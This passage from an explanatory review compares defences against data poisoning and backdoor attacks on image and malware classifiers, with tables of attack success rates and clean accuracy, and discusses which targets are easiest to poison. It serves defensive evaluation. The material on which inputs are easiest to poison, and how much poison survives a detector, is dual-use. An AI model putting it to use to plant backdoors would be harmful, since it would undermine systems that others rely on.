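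The results also suggest that correcting a poisoned label can be better than deleting the file. On the first dataset, when at most 10% of the altered malware had the wrong label, the classifier generally recognised new altered malware better than one trained without any. When 20% or more had the wrong label, it did worse, whatever the amount of altered malware. If the attacker mislabelled all of these files, a defender who found and corrected 80% of the labels would still have a worse classifier than before the attack. On the second dataset, the classifier was still better at recognising altered malware with 20% of the labels wrong, so the recall a defender needs depends on the data.

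### An example of filtering and retraining

Han and colleagues evaluate SAGE by training a new model after each defence has removed the images it flags. They want the attack to fail, clean accuracy to stay close to that of a model trained on clean data, and the defence to discard few images. They report results for all three goals because a defence could achieve the first by deleting most of the dataset, or the last two by deleting nothing.

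The next table adds the results of retraining to the earlier detection results for medium-strength gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons left | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 20 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 461 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 449 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 440 | 5% | 87.9% |

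The attack success rate is the same against SAGE and EPIC, but EPIC discards 22 times as many images. Han and colleagues use this comparison to argue that papers should report the number of images removed as well as the attack success rate.

The result for Deep k-NN is harder to explain, because the defence left 92% of the poison in the data, yet the ASR fell from 95% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell by almost five points, although Deep k-NN removed less than half a percent of the images. Removing so few images could hardly cause that drop, so the training settings may have differed between the undefended and defended models. If so, the change in training could also have weakened the attack, and the table would overstate what the defences achieved. A run with 225 randomly chosen images removed would test this.

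On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE removed 126 of the 250 poisons, and the ASR fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if a large enough share of its poisons survives. This explanation is plausible, but the drop is only four successes in 20 trials. Meta-Sift removed about three poisons, and the ASR rose by the same amount, to 50%. Removing three poisons is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so differences of this size could be chance.

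For backdoors, Han and colleagues measured the ASR on 9,000 triggered test images per model, which gives a much finer scale. They report using the same training settings for every attack. Besides Narcissus, the table includes three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that chooses which images to poison to make it more effective. FLARE is an existing defence that looks for unusual activity in all of a network's hidden layers.

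| Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR after SAGE | Clean accuracy after SAGE | ASR after FLARE | Clean accuracy after FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 7.2% | 49.4% |

FLARE has the lower ASR in every row, but its models misclassify about half of clean images. A model that guessed at random among the ten classes would have an ASR of 10%, so a low ASR is a good result only if clean accuracy is high.

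SAGE preserves clean accuracy much better, but leaves backdoors that an attacker could still use. With an ASR of 46%, the attacker would need about two different triggered images on average to get one success. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attempts the system allows and how much harm one success would do.

### What an average ASR can hide

For attacks on particular inputs, the ASR is usually an average over several targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much those targets can differ. They used gradient matching to make models misclassify 100 test images of aircraft. They tried all nine wrong classes for each image and repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

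The average attack success rate of 78.9% poorly describes many of the pairs of image and wrong class. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.7% of the pairs, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.4%.

Xu and colleagues predict which images are easy to poison by training 100 models on clean data for 40 epochs (passes through the data). For each test image, they calculate how often the models classified it correctly, across all models and epochs. Among aircraft images, the 50 classified correctly most often had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 47.3%, compared with 93.8% for the 50 classified correctly least often. A model seems easier to push towards a wrong answer on an image if its answer for that image often changes during training.

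The finished model's confidence was not a useful substitute. In one test, two groups of aircraft images both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but their attack success rates were 46.8% and 90.5%.

For 200 randomly chosen images of one class, the share of correct answers had a correlation of only −0.14 with the ASR of gradient matching, so the large contrast above depends on comparing the extremes. The share also did not predict the ASR consistently on Tiny ImageNet, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the dataset having too few training images per class.

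How much protection a detector gives depends on the target. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on images of dogs with less poison. The recall values in the table are calculated as the recall that would leave the stated number of poisons if the attacker had planted 500.

| Poisons in the training data | Equivalent recall | ASR on hard targets | ASR on easy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
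| 250 | 50% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 125 | 75% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 90% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

A detector with 75% recall would protect some of the hard targets but almost none of the easy ones. This is an approximation, because Xu and colleagues designed each attack for the amount of poison it used. The poisons that survive a detector come from a larger attack and might work less well without the ones it removed.

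Some apparent attack successes would also occur without any poison. In 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of an image and a wrong class, a model trained on clean data already gave the image the attacker's label, so Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs from part of their analysis.

Xu and colleagues recommend evaluating an attack by reporting its ASR on the targets that are hardest to poison. A defender needs the ASR that remains on the easiest targets, and on any inputs where a mistake would be especially harmful. An average ASR of 20% after filtering could mean that the attack works one time in five on every target, or every time on a fifth of them.

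To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to repeat the training several times for each target. Each of Han and colleagues' 20 trials uses a different target, so an ASR of 5% means that the attack succeeded on one of the 20 targets. It might succeed on that target every time the training is repeated.
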